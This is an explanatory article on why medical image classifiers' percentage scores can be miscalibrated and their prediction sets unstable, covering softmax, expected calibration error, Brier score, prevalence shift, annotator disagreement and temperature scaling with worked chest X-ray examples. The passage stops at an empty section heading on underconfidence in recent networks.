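# Unreliable class probabilities and unstable prediction sets in high-stakes image classification

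## What a classifier reports about a medical image

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one or more categories from a fixed list. In medicine the image may be an X-ray, a photograph of the skin or a microscope slide, and the categories are diseases or visible signs of disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks, formulas with millions of adjustable numbers that developers tune on labelled images. Such a network usually computes a number between 0 and 1 for each category, which clinical software often displays as a percentage. These percentages may not match how often the network is right, and a change to the image that has no bearing on the diagnosis may alter the result. Both weaknesses limit what a clinician can conclude from the percentages.

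Chest X-rays show both the use and the difficulty of such numbers. Pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. Infiltrates are areas inside the lung where pus, blood or other material has replaced air. Both appear as pale regions on the film, and *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* (2025), an MIT research announcement, gives them as an example of findings that can look very much alike. The distinction matters because a doctor may drain a large effusion with a needle, whereas an infiltrate caused by bacteria calls for antibiotics.

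Hospitals already use software that gives numerical scores for such findings. Giuliani, Masci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program that checks for ten kinds of abnormality and gives a percentage for each one it marks. *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules* describes a hospital that has run a version of the program on all its chest X-rays since March 2021, marking lesions that score above 15%. Other products do not show the score. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, evaluated one that gives only a yes or no for each of seven findings, with the cut-off at 0.50. They had no access to the underlying scores, so they could not check whether the scores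 were accurate.

### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) shrank the images in *ChestX-ray8*, a collection of 108,948 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, from roughly 2,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. Their networks process this grid in layers. The early layers slide small filters across the image and record where simple patterns such as edges occur, and later layers combine these into larger shapes and textures. A pooling layer condenses the resulting maps into one list of numbers for the whole image. The prediction layer then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products, using a separate set of weights for each finding.

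The sum for one finding is its *logit*. A logit can be any number, negative or positive, and has no unit. A higher one means that the patterns in the image count more strongly towards that finding, but a logit of 2.85 has no meaning until someone compares it with the others. The softmax function makes the comparison. For $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the *class score* of class $i$ is

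$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential turns every logit into a positive number, and the division makes the results sum to one. Take an invented chest X-ray and a network with five classes, one of them atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung:

| Class | Logit $z_i$ | $e^{z_i}$ | Class score $p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 2.85 | 17.3 | 0.52 |
| Infiltrate | 2.20 | 9.0 | 0.27 |
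| Atelectasis | 1.39 | 4.0 | 0.12 |
| Pneumonia | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| No finding | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

The exponentials add up to 33.3, and 17.3 divided by 33.3 is 0.52. Only the differences between logits affect the class scores, so adding 10 to all five logits would change none of the scores. Effusion's logit is 0.65 higher than infiltrate's, so its class score is $e^{0.65} \approx 1.9$ times as large.

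The scores look like probabilities because softmax makes them non-negative and makes them sum to one. Even a photograph of a bicycle would receive five scores that sum to one, because softmax divides the total among the listed classes. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls softmax values pseudo-probabilities and points out that normalising them does not make them match reality.

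### One finding or several

The five-class example assumes that each image has one main finding, but real chest X-rays often have more than one. Of the 940 patients in Basar and colleagues' study, 441 had at least one visible target finding, and those 441 had 698 findings in total. In ChestX-ray8, 4,017 of the 6,331 images with effusion (63%) carry at least one other label, as do 57% of those with atelectasis and 46% of those with infiltration. *C$^2$A* (2026) reports a similar pattern in CheXpert, another large public collection, where 54% of atelectasis cases also have effusion.

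Developers of chest X-ray software usually respond by dropping softmax. *CheXNet* (2017), an influential early system, computes 14 logits and passes each separately through the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each result estimates the probability that one finding is present, so the 14 need not sum to one. An image with an obvious effusion and an obvious infiltrate can receive 0.9 for both. Softmax doesn't allow this because its outputs must sum to one. Under softmax, the 0.27 in the example estimates the probability that infiltrate is the main finding, not the probability that an infiltrate is present.

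Papers also differ in how they represent "no finding." *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (2018) adds it as a fifteenth label to the 14 abnormality labels, while Wang and colleagues assign no labels to a normal image.

The example is also simplified because its classes overlap. An infiltrate is something a radiologist sees, and pneumonia is one possible cause of it. *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports* notes that doctors usually diagnose pneumonia from a combination of clinical signs and other tests, and that annotators agreed less often on that label than on "infiltrate". Some of the uncertainty between the two classes therefore comes from the vocabulary, and a better network would not remove it. The labels also contain errors. Wang and colleagues used a computer to extract them from radiologists' written reports.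 When they tested the method on reports that people had annotated by hand, 74% of its infiltration labels and 66% of its pneumonia labels were correct.

The simplification is still useful because, in their standard form, methods for producing sets of diagnoses assume that each image has exactly one true class. Some medical tasks fit that assumption. For instance, the network in *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* sorts X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia.

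### What the output ought to mean

A class score should match a frequency. If a network gives many X-rays a score of 0.52 for effusion, about 52% of them should have effusion as their true class. This agreement is called *calibration*. Zewe's MIT News article *When to trust an AI model* gives a similar example, in which a model that is 49 percent confident of a pleural effusion should be right 49 percent of the time. Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, so one patient's result can't show whether 0.52 was correct. A score on a scale from 0 to 100 is not necessarily calibrated. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) ran Lunit's program on X-rays of 958 children. The manufacturer's cut-off for adults is 15, but in the children the sum of sensitivity (the share of ill patients flagged) and specificity (the share of healthy patients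 cleared) was highest at a cut-off of 44.5. If the scores were calibrated, that best cut-off would equal the share of patients who have a finding, which was 20.9%. The estimate of the best cut-off is rough because there were only 200 positive cases, but the gap suggests that the scores were too high for children.

A *prediction set* is a list of classes given instead of a single answer. For the example X-ray, it might contain effusion, infiltrate and atelectasis. Conformal prediction, the family of methods that produces these sets, uses held-out labelled images to decide how many of the top-ranked classes to include. The user chooses an error rate, say 10%, and the method aims to include the true class in at least 90% of cases. This share is called the *coverage*. It is an average over many patients, so it does not give the chance that this particular patient's set contains the true class.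 A larger set ideally signals a harder image, but a set of all five classes would always contain the true class and be of no help. As Hullman and colleagues observe, the set also does not show which of its classes are more credible, so the clinician has to choose among them by other means.

A *perturbation* is a small change to the image that leaves the correct diagnosis the same. It may be geometric, such as a left-right flip or a rotation by a few degrees, or it may alter the pixel values through slight brightening, random noise or compression that removes fine detail. It may also be a deliberate attack, in which someone computes a pattern of pixel changes, often too faint to see, that pushes the network towards a wrong class. What counts as small depends on the diagnosis. A left-right flip puts the heart on the wrong side of the chest, which makes no difference to the five classes in the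 example but would change the correct answer in a search for dextrocardia, a condition in which the heart points to the right. Compression heavy enough to erase a small nodule also changes which diagnosis the image supports. Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, use rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to a tenth of the image's height, and they acknowledge that some of the 12 alterations on their longer list do not always preserve the right answer.

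### The two complaints

MIT's announcement of 1 May 2025 presented the work of Shanmugam and colleagues to a general audience, and it makes two complaints about existing practice. The first concerns the percentages: a user can hardly trust a model's stated confidence, because much earlier research has shown that these probabilities can be inaccurate. The second concerns the sets that conformal methods offer instead. Tiny changes such as a slight rotation can yield entirely different sets. (MIT also objects that the sets are often too large, and the researchers' remedy, which averages predictions over altered copies of an image, mainly targets size.)

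Evidence for the first complaint dates back to at least 2017, when *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues) found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. Recent medical results are mixed. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) tested five models on retinal images and found average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 4.38 to 15.38, evidently in percentage points. In *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, all the chest X-ray models stayed below 10 points. MIT's "can be inaccurate" describes this evidence fairly, but it would be an overstatement to say that every medical classifier reports badly wrong percentages.

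The published figure for the second complaint supports a narrower claim than the announcement's wording. Shanmugam and colleagues report that flipping every image in ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, changes the size of the prediction set for 75% of images when the coverage target is 99%. At least that share of sets therefore gained or lost a class. But sets at that target are large, averaging about 38 classes in the paper's baseline tests, and losing one class counts as a change just as replacing all 38 would. The paper's three datasets cover everyday photographs, plants and animals, and birds, with no medical images, so the figure cannot be applied to a list of five chest findings.

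### Why false percentages matter more in diagnosis

A clinician may have to act on a diagnosis that a classifier ranks fourth. Hullman and colleagues describe a telehealth doctor who looks at a photograph of a patient's skin together with a model's output. A moderate probability of a rare but deadly condition could be reason enough to send the patient straight to a specialist, even if another diagnosis is more likely. In photo tagging, people mostly use the top label, and an inaccurate probability usually matters less. If a program tags a picture "beach" at 90% when 60% would have been accurate, the owner can still see whether it shows a beach.

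An error in the class score can change whether a doctor orders a follow-up test. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary test. The test is then worthwhile whenever the probability of pneumonia exceeds 1 in 21, or about 0.048. With the class score of 0.06 in the example, the doctor should order it. But if only 2% of patients with that score have pneumonia, the test is not worthwhile. If the network had instead reported 0.03 for patients of whom 6% are ill, the doctor would skip a worthwhile test. Pneumonia could have the same rank among the classes in each case, so a correct ranking does not prevent these errors.

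Errors at the top of the list can instead hide how uncertain a diagnosis is. *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, a paper on bone lesions, gives the example of a model that assigns 48.3% to "malignant" and 44.1% to "benign". The narrow margin alerts the clinician to a borderline case that needs further investigation. If the model assigned 99% to "malignant" for the same image, the clinician would not get this warning.

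A clinician is also less able than the owner of a holiday photograph to notice a mistake, because people consult the software when the image is hard to read. Giuliani and colleagues had two radiologists with less than a year's experience read 500 chest X-rays, first alone and three months later with Lunit's program. With the program they missed far fewer findings, but their specificity fell, from 93.2% to 87.8% for one and from 95.5% to 89.5% for the other. In some of the discordant cases they had accepted the program's false alarms without critical review. The senior radiologist who set the reference standard also used the program, which probably makes the program look better than it is. The study did not vary the percentages the program displayed, so it can't separate their effect from that of the marks on the image.

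## How class scores are checked and why training distorts them

Calibration can only be measured over a group of predictions, so developers run the finished network on hundreds or thousands of labeled images it was not trained on. They then compare the scores with how often the network was right. They can do this for the highest-scoring class alone or for every class, and a network can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

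### The top class and the rest of the list

Most published figures concern the top class. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the class with the highest score and $\hat{P}$ for that score, which researchers usually call the network's confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $Y$ is the true class. This is the agreement between score and frequency described earlier, applied to the top class alone. No real network achieves it exactly. Nor can anyone test it exactly, since confidence can take any value in the range and a finite test set has few images, or none, at each value.

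A stricter definition makes the same demand of every class. For each class $k$, among all images that receive a score of $q$ for that class, a share $q$ must truly belong to it. The difference matters most for rare diseases. Take 1,000 invented chest X-rays to which a network gives identical scores:

| Class | Class score | Cases the score implies | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.80 | 800 | 800 |
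| Infiltrate | 0.10 | 100 | 70 |
| Atelectasis | 0.05 | 50 | 50 |
| Pneumonia | 0.03 | 30 | 60 |
| No finding | 0.02 | 20 | 20 |

The top class is effusion on every image, and it is right in exactly 80% of cases, so the network passes the top-class test. But the true rate of pneumonia is 6%, twice the network's score for it. Suppose a doctor orders a follow-up test whenever the probability of pneumonia exceeds 0.048, the threshold worked out earlier. Using the network's scores, the doctor would test none of these patients, although the true rate is high enough to make the test worthwhile for all of them.

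Real scores vary from image to image, but a rare disease seldom has the highest score, so a test that uses only the highest score still ignores almost all of that disease's scores.

### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

Researchers cannot check each confidence value separately, so they sort the test images into bins of similar confidence. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. For each bin, they compute the average confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of images whose top class is correct. A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence, with one bar for each bin. If the network is calibrated, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal show overconfidence, and bars above it show underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many images each bin holds, and a large gap may come from only a few images, so Guo and colleagues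 print a histogram of the confidence values above the diagram.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For $n$ images in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of images in a bin. Each gap counts in proportion to the number of images behind it. Suppose a network's results on 1,000 images fall into three bins:

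| Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of images × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.042 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points. All three bins are overconfident, so this equals the difference between average confidence over all images (0.852) and overall accuracy (0.780).

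The seven-point gap means the model makes more than three times as many errors as its confidence implies. At a confidence of 0.97, it should misclassify 18 of the 600 images in the top bin, but it misclassifies 60. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025), a doctoral thesis largely about medical images, describes systems that send low-confidence images to a physician for review. If a hospital used such a system and sent only images with confidence below 0.90, no physician would review those 60 images.

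### What the grouping hides

Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. A bin might hold 200 images with a confidence of 0.75, half from adults and half from children. If the network is right on 95% of the adults and 55% of the children, its accuracy over the bin is 75% and the bin adds nothing to the ECE. But a paediatrician using the network would see scores that are 20 points too high. Finer bins would not reveal the problem, because all the images have the same confidence, so the children have to be checked separately.

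Using few bins tends to make the ECE too low, but using many bins with few images tends to make it too high. If a perfectly calibrated network has 25 images in a bin at 0.80, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.80 by about 6 points on average through chance alone. The ECE takes the absolute value of every gap, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling. Two papers that use different bins or test sets of different sizes may therefore report ECEs that are not comparable.

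An average can also hide a large gap in one bin. In addition to the ECE, Guo and colleagues report the *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin (0.09 in the example). For one of their networks it was 35.5 percentage points, while the ECE was 16.5. They warn that this measure is very sensitive to how the bins are drawn and is poorly suited to small test sets.

The class-wise ECE is the average of the ECEs computed separately for each class. It covers the lower-ranked classes, but it can still hide a large relative error on a rare disease. In the table of 1,000 X-rays, the gaps are 0.03 for infiltrate, 0.03 for pneumonia and zero for the other three classes, so the average is 0.012. That score looks excellent even though the network reports only half the true risk of pneumonia.

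No version of the ECE measures whether the scores are useful. A network that is right on 78% of images and reports 0.78 for every one of them has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence does nothing to separate easy images from hard ones. The *Brier score* does respond to this difference. It compares every class score with the truth, without any bins:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2,$$

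where $p_{ik}$ is the score of class $k$ on image $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lower is better. The chest X-ray in the opening example had scores of 0.52, 0.27, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03. If effusion is the true class, the image contributes 0.32 to the sum. If infiltrate is, it contributes 0.82.

If half the patients have a disease, a network that gives every patient a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero. So does a network that gives 0.9 to the class it favours and is right 90% of the time. Their Brier scores, however, are 0.50 and 0.18. The Brier score is also a *strictly proper* scoring rule: its expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. But it combines calibration and the ability to tell classes apart in one number, so a score of 0.18 alone does not show whether the probabilities are wrong or the images are hard. Researchers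 therefore usually report it alongside the ECE.

### The finding of 2017 and its first revision

A 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, which Guo and colleagues cite, found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet was wrong on 44.9% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.9 points. ResNet was wrong on only 27.8%, but its ECE was 16.5 points because its confidence had risen more than its accuracy.

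Other networks in the study showed the same problem to different degrees. Across 15 combinations of network and image collection, none involving medical images, the ECE ranged from 0.4 to 16.5 points, and the paper gives 4 to 10 as typical. The lowest value came from photographs of house numbers, where the network was right 98% of the time, so its confidence could not exceed its accuracy by much.

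Guo and colleagues also varied the design of their networks. Deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, as did networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passed between layers to make training easier. Networks trained with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a lower ECE. The researchers claim only that these features are associated with miscalibration, not that they cause it.

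*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated, although many readers had concluded from the earlier results that calibration suffers as models become larger and more accurate. The study was much larger, covering 180 classifiers from 16 families and 79 datasets, including artificially degraded photographs. Models without convolutions, the small sliding filters described earlier, did especially well. These include vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. The tendency for calibration to worsen with size was weaker in the recent designs. Neither size nor the amount of preliminary training fully explained the differences between families, and the researchers concluded that architecture plays a major part. Because binning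 can bias the ECE in either direction, they also used the Brier score as a check.

The 2017 result therefore applies to the convolutional networks of its time, and a hospital can't infer from it that a given newer product is overconfident. The 2021 result doesn't establish that a newer product is safe either, because training and deployment can distort the scores of more than one architecture.

### Why training keeps enlarging the logits

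Developers usually train a classifier by adjusting its weights in small steps to lower the average *cross-entropy loss* over the training images. For one image, the loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the score the classifier gives to the labelled class. The loss is zero when that score is 1 and grows without limit as the score approaches 0.

Suppose that on some image three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and that the first class is correct. Its softmax score is 0.67. The ranking is already right, but the loss is still 0.41, and doubling all three logits lowers it:

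| Logits | Top score | Loss if the top class is correct | Loss if the second class is correct | Average loss if the top class is right 80% of the time and the second 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.61 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 0.54 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.65 |

The ranking is the same in every row, so the network makes the same decisions, including the same mistakes. A network with enough adjustable weights can learn to classify nearly all of its training images correctly. The third column then applies to almost every training image, and larger logits always lower the loss on those images.

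The network still gets some new images wrong. The last column shows the loss on new images if it is right on 80% of them. As the logits grow, this loss falls and then rises, because each confident mistake adds more to the loss than several confident correct predictions remove. The loss is lowest when the original logits are multiplied by about 1.7, which gives a top score of 0.83, close to the true rate of 80%. Training on images that the network already classifies perfectly pushes the scores past this point. In the bottom row, the network's confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is still 80%.

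Guo and colleagues observed this divergence while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. When they reduced the size of the training steps at the 250th pass through the training images, both the error rate and the loss on the test images dropped at once. The test loss then rose again while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%. A developer who judges the network by its accuracy therefore has reason to continue training even though its probabilities are getting worse. Weight decay works against this tendency because smaller weights generally produce smaller logits. In their experiments, strengthening weight decay kept improving calibration well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy.

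*Confidence–Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) traces overconfidence in medical classifiers to the same kind of training. Medical image collections are often small, so a large network can more easily fit every training image.

The cross-entropy loss, averaged over the whole population of images, is lowest when the scores equal the true probabilities. Training distorts the scores because it minimises this loss repeatedly over a limited set of images, until the network fits that set better than it fits other images. This also explains why a simple correction can help. In *temperature scaling*, for example, developers divide all logits by one number, which they choose using held-out images.

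### Images unlike any in the training data

Suppose the five-class chest network is given an X-ray whose only abnormality is a broken rib. None of the five classes describes it, but the scores must still sum to one, so at least one class gets 0.20 or more. A top score of 0.20 would be a useful warning, but it requires five equal logits, and nothing in ordinary training makes the logits equal on unfamiliar images. The network applies its learned weights to whatever patterns its filters detect. If the edge of the broken bone resembles the edge of a fluid level, effusion may get a logit of 5 while the others stay near 0, giving it a score of about 0.97.

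With a separate sigmoid for each finding, all five scores can be low, but nothing ensures that they will be, because the logits come from the same weighted sums.

There is only indirect experimental evidence of what happens when the correct class is missing from the model's list. Minderer and colleagues found that overconfidence grew as test photographs moved further from the training data, because confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. But these photographs were altered pictures of familiar objects, so the correct class was still on the list.

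A Bayesian neural network should in principle handle strange images better. It learns a range of plausible values for each weight, not just one, and averages its predictions over many draws from those ranges. If the predictions for an image vary between draws, the averaged scores are lower. Computing the exact ranges is infeasible, so developers approximate them. Xu and colleagues cite large-scale evaluations in which networks built on one common approximation were often overconfident on inputs outside the training distribution. The researchers they cite attribute this to the approximation making the ranges too narrow, not to the Bayesian principle.

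### A disease that is rarer in the clinic

Developers often assemble training sets with many more sick patients than a clinic sees, so that the network has enough examples to learn from. The scores then reflect the wrong starting point. Let $D$ mean that the patient has the disease and $x$ stand for the image. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, is

$$\frac{P(D \mid x)}{P(\text{not } D \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid D)}{P(x \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}.$$

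The left side is the odds of disease given the image. The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more common such an image is among the sick than among the healthy. The second factor is the odds of disease before the image is seen, which depend only on the prevalence.

Suppose half of the training patients had the disease and the network's scores were perfectly calibrated on them. A score of 0.80 means odds of 0.80 to 0.20, or 4. The prior odds were 1, so the likelihood ratio is also 4. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, the prior odds are 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. The new odds are $4 \times 1/19 = 4/19$, so the probability of disease is $4/(4+19) = 0.17$, but the network still displays 0.80.

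The same result follows from counting patients. Suppose the images of 20% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones receive this score, which gives the ratio of 4. Among 2,000 patients in the clinic, 100 are sick and 1,900 are healthy. The images of 20 sick patients and 95 healthy ones therefore receive the score, so 20 of these 115 patients, or 17%, are sick.

| Prevalence in the clinic | True probability behind a displayed 0.80 |
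|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.04 |

This distortion can be far larger than the 4 to 10 points that Guo and colleagues found typical, and it would affect even a network that was perfectly calibrated after training. A good ECE on the developer's own test images does not rule it out, because those images usually have the same mix of sick and healthy patients as the training set. Guo and colleagues state that the correction methods they compare assume the training, validation and test images all come from one distribution.

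A hospital that knows the disease's prevalence in both the training set and its own clinic can correct the score. The correction assumes that sick patients in the clinic produce the same kinds of image as sick patients in the training set, and that the same is true of healthy patients. This is doubtful when a specialist centre supplied the training images and a general practice uses the network. The centre's patients tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see, so the likelihood ratio changes as well as the prevalence.

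### One label where experts disagree

Medical labels are often uncertain, although the discussion so far has assumed that each test image has one correct class. Penso points to errors by software that extracts labels from written reports and to disagreement among physicians about the same image. His experiments suggest that such label noise disrupts the methods for correcting class scores even more than it disrupts network training.

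If seven of ten dermatologists call a lesion melanoma and three call it a harmless mole, a majority vote records "melanoma" and discards the other three opinions. Training then pushes the network's score for melanoma towards 1. A network that gives melanoma a score of 0.97 on many such images looks well calibrated because the recorded label is nearly always melanoma, but a dermatologist picked at random would call the lesion melanoma only 70% of the time.

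Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, measured the size of this effect. Instead of comparing the network with the majority label, they drew a label for each image at random from the spread of expert opinions, computed the ECE, and averaged it over 100 such draws. They did this for the original scores, for scores corrected by temperature scaling with majority labels, and for scores corrected by the same method with the full spread of opinions. Three of their image results, with ECE in percentage points, were:

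| Image collection | Network | Original scores | Corrected with majority labels | Corrected with the spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (everyday photographs) | ResNet-50 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | EfficientNet-B4 | 25.9 | 18.7 | 9.8 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | ResNet-18 | 34.6 | 22.3 | 5.1 |

The usual correction with majority labels leaves most of the error uncorrected. More elaborate corrections that used the same labels did no better. The most flexible one left an ECE of 20.0 on ISIC 2019, slightly worse than the single-number method. Vision transformers had no consistent advantage. Their ECE before correction was 21.3 on ISIC 2019 but 37.6 on DermaMNIST.

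The two skin results need caution because the dermatologists' opinions were simulated. Tao and colleagues simulated nine annotators per image for ISIC 2019, with average agreement of 75%, and five for DermaMNIST, with average agreement of about 65%. The simulated ISIC 2019 annotators mistake melanoma for a mole in 14% of cases, whether the lesion is obvious or borderline, whereas real disagreement is concentrated on borderline lesions. Tao and colleagues advise against relying on the absolute size of the errors in these two collections. CIFAR-10H has about 51 real human judgements for each photograph, and its errors are much smaller.

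*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026), a single-author preprint, reaches a milder conclusion for images. Dogah also used temperature scaling, fitted it once to single labels and once to the spread of human answers, and compared the Brier scores of the two versions. The version fitted to single labels was worse in all nine combinations of model and dataset. But for the three networks tested on CIFAR-10H, the difference averaged only 0.003, and for the largest it was about 3% of the Brier score. The difference averaged 0.079 for language models judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which people disagree far more. The study included no medical images.

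The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. On CIFAR-10H, using the spread of annotators' opinions cut the ECE of Tao and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 4.3 to 1.5 points, but its Brier score fell only from 0.112 to 0.110. The ECE measures only the error in stated confidence, while most of the Brier score comes from other sources, so the same improvement barely changes it. On ISIC 2019, with simulated annotators, the Brier score fell from 0.559 to 0.529. Disagreement therefore seems to matter in proportion to how common it is, so it is a minor issue for clear photographs and potentially a serious one for skin lesions. Measurements with several real specialists per image would settle how serious. Tao and colleagues suggest using VinDr-CXR, which has 15,000 chest X-rays, each read independently by three radiologists.

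The spread of opinions is a better target for some findings than for others. If a biopsy can establish whether a lesion is melanoma, a patient wants to know the probability that the biopsy would show melanoma, and a vote among people looking at a photograph is only a rough guide to that. For findings such as an infiltrate, which is defined by what a radiologist sees, there may be no better standard than radiologists' opinions.

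### The group and the patient

Even without these distortions, a network's scores would still be frequencies for groups of patients. Suppose 100 patients receive a score of 0.80 for effusion and 80 of them have it, as calibration requires. Suppose also that 60 of the images show a textbook effusion and all 60 of those patients have the condition, while the other 40 show a faint shadow and half of those patients have it. The score of 0.80 is correct for the 100 together, but too low for the 60 and much too high for the 40.

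Tao and colleagues created such a case with artificial data in which some points clearly belonged to one class and others were deliberately ambiguous. Temperature scaling with majority labels reduced the ECE measured against those labels from 3.3 to 1.1 points, which most developers would accept. But the ECE measured against the true mixture of classes rose from 6.3 to 9.6 points, and the remaining error was concentrated in the ambiguous points.

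The same patient also belongs to many groups. A score may be calibrated over all patients in a hospital but wrong for those who are over 80, have a fever, or were X-rayed on the portable machine. A test on all patients can't reveal this, and testing smaller and smaller groups eventually leaves too few cases to measure calibration reliably. A radiologist who can see that the shadow is faint, or who knows that the patient has had a lung removed, may therefore have good reason to depart from a displayed 80% even when the network is well calibrated overall.

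## Over- and underconfidence in current models, and what recalibration repairs

A developer can often correct a network's class scores without retraining the network. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, adjusts every score with a single number fitted on held-out images. This adjustment may need to lower or raise the network's confidence. Guo and colleagues found overconfident networks in 2017, but several of the more accurate networks since then are underconfident on familiar images.

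### Dividing the logits by one number

Temperature scaling needs a finished network and a set of labelled images that played no part in its training. The developer runs the network on those images and records the logits, leaving the network's weights alone. The next step is to divide all the logits by a positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

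The developer tries different values of $T$ and keeps the one with the lowest average cross-entropy loss on the held-out images. The software then divides the logits of every new image by this temperature. A temperature above 1 brings the logits closer together and lowers the network's confidence, while a temperature below 1 does the opposite.

The overconfident network in the earlier table of losses, with logits of 6, 3 and 0, has a best temperature of about 1.74. This temperature lowers the top score from 0.95 to 0.83, still slightly above the true rate of 0.80, because a single temperature has to fit the frequencies of three classes.

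Applied to the chest X-ray from the opening example, three temperatures give these class scores:

| Class | Logit | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ (unchanged) | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 2.85 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Infiltrate | 2.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Atelectasis | 1.39 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Pneumonia | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| No finding | 0.00 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The order of the classes is the same in every column, because dividing two logits by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger. The top class and the network's accuracy therefore never change. But a doctor's decision can change. With the earlier threshold of 0.048 for a follow-up test, the doctor would test for pneumonia at temperatures of 1 and 2 but not at 0.5.

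Temperature scaling preserves the order of images by confidence when there are two classes, but can change it when there are more. Suppose one image has logits of 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and another has 0.5, 0, −10, −10 and −10. Their top scores are 0.65 and 0.62. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.40 and 0.56, so the second image now has the higher confidence.

In the hypothetical group of 1,000 X-rays, effusion's score of 0.80 was correct, but pneumonia's score of 0.03 was half the true rate. No temperature can make both scores correct. Raising pneumonia's score to 0.06 takes a temperature of about 1.4, which lowers effusion's to 0.66. Pneumonia would also still rank below atelectasis, even though pneumonia was more common.

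### More flexible corrections

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of a score, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by one fitted number and adds another. The added number matters when a disease is rarer in the clinic than in the training set. In the earlier example, a displayed 0.80 should have been 0.17, and subtracting 2.94 makes that correction by moving the log-odds from 1.39 to −1.56. Temperature scaling can't do this, because dividing 1.39 by a positive temperature leaves a positive number, so the score can't fall below 0.5.

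Isotonic regression assumes only that predictions with higher scores are right at least as often as those with lower scores. It sorts the held-out predictions by score. If a group was right less often than the lower-scoring group next to it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined frequency of correct predictions. The result is a step function that converts old scores into new ones. Spline calibration instead fits a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that join at fixed points.

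Both methods can correct a network that is overconfident in one range of scores and underconfident in another. But they need more labelled images than temperature scaling, because a flexible curve can fit chance variation in a small sample.

### Underconfidence in recent networks

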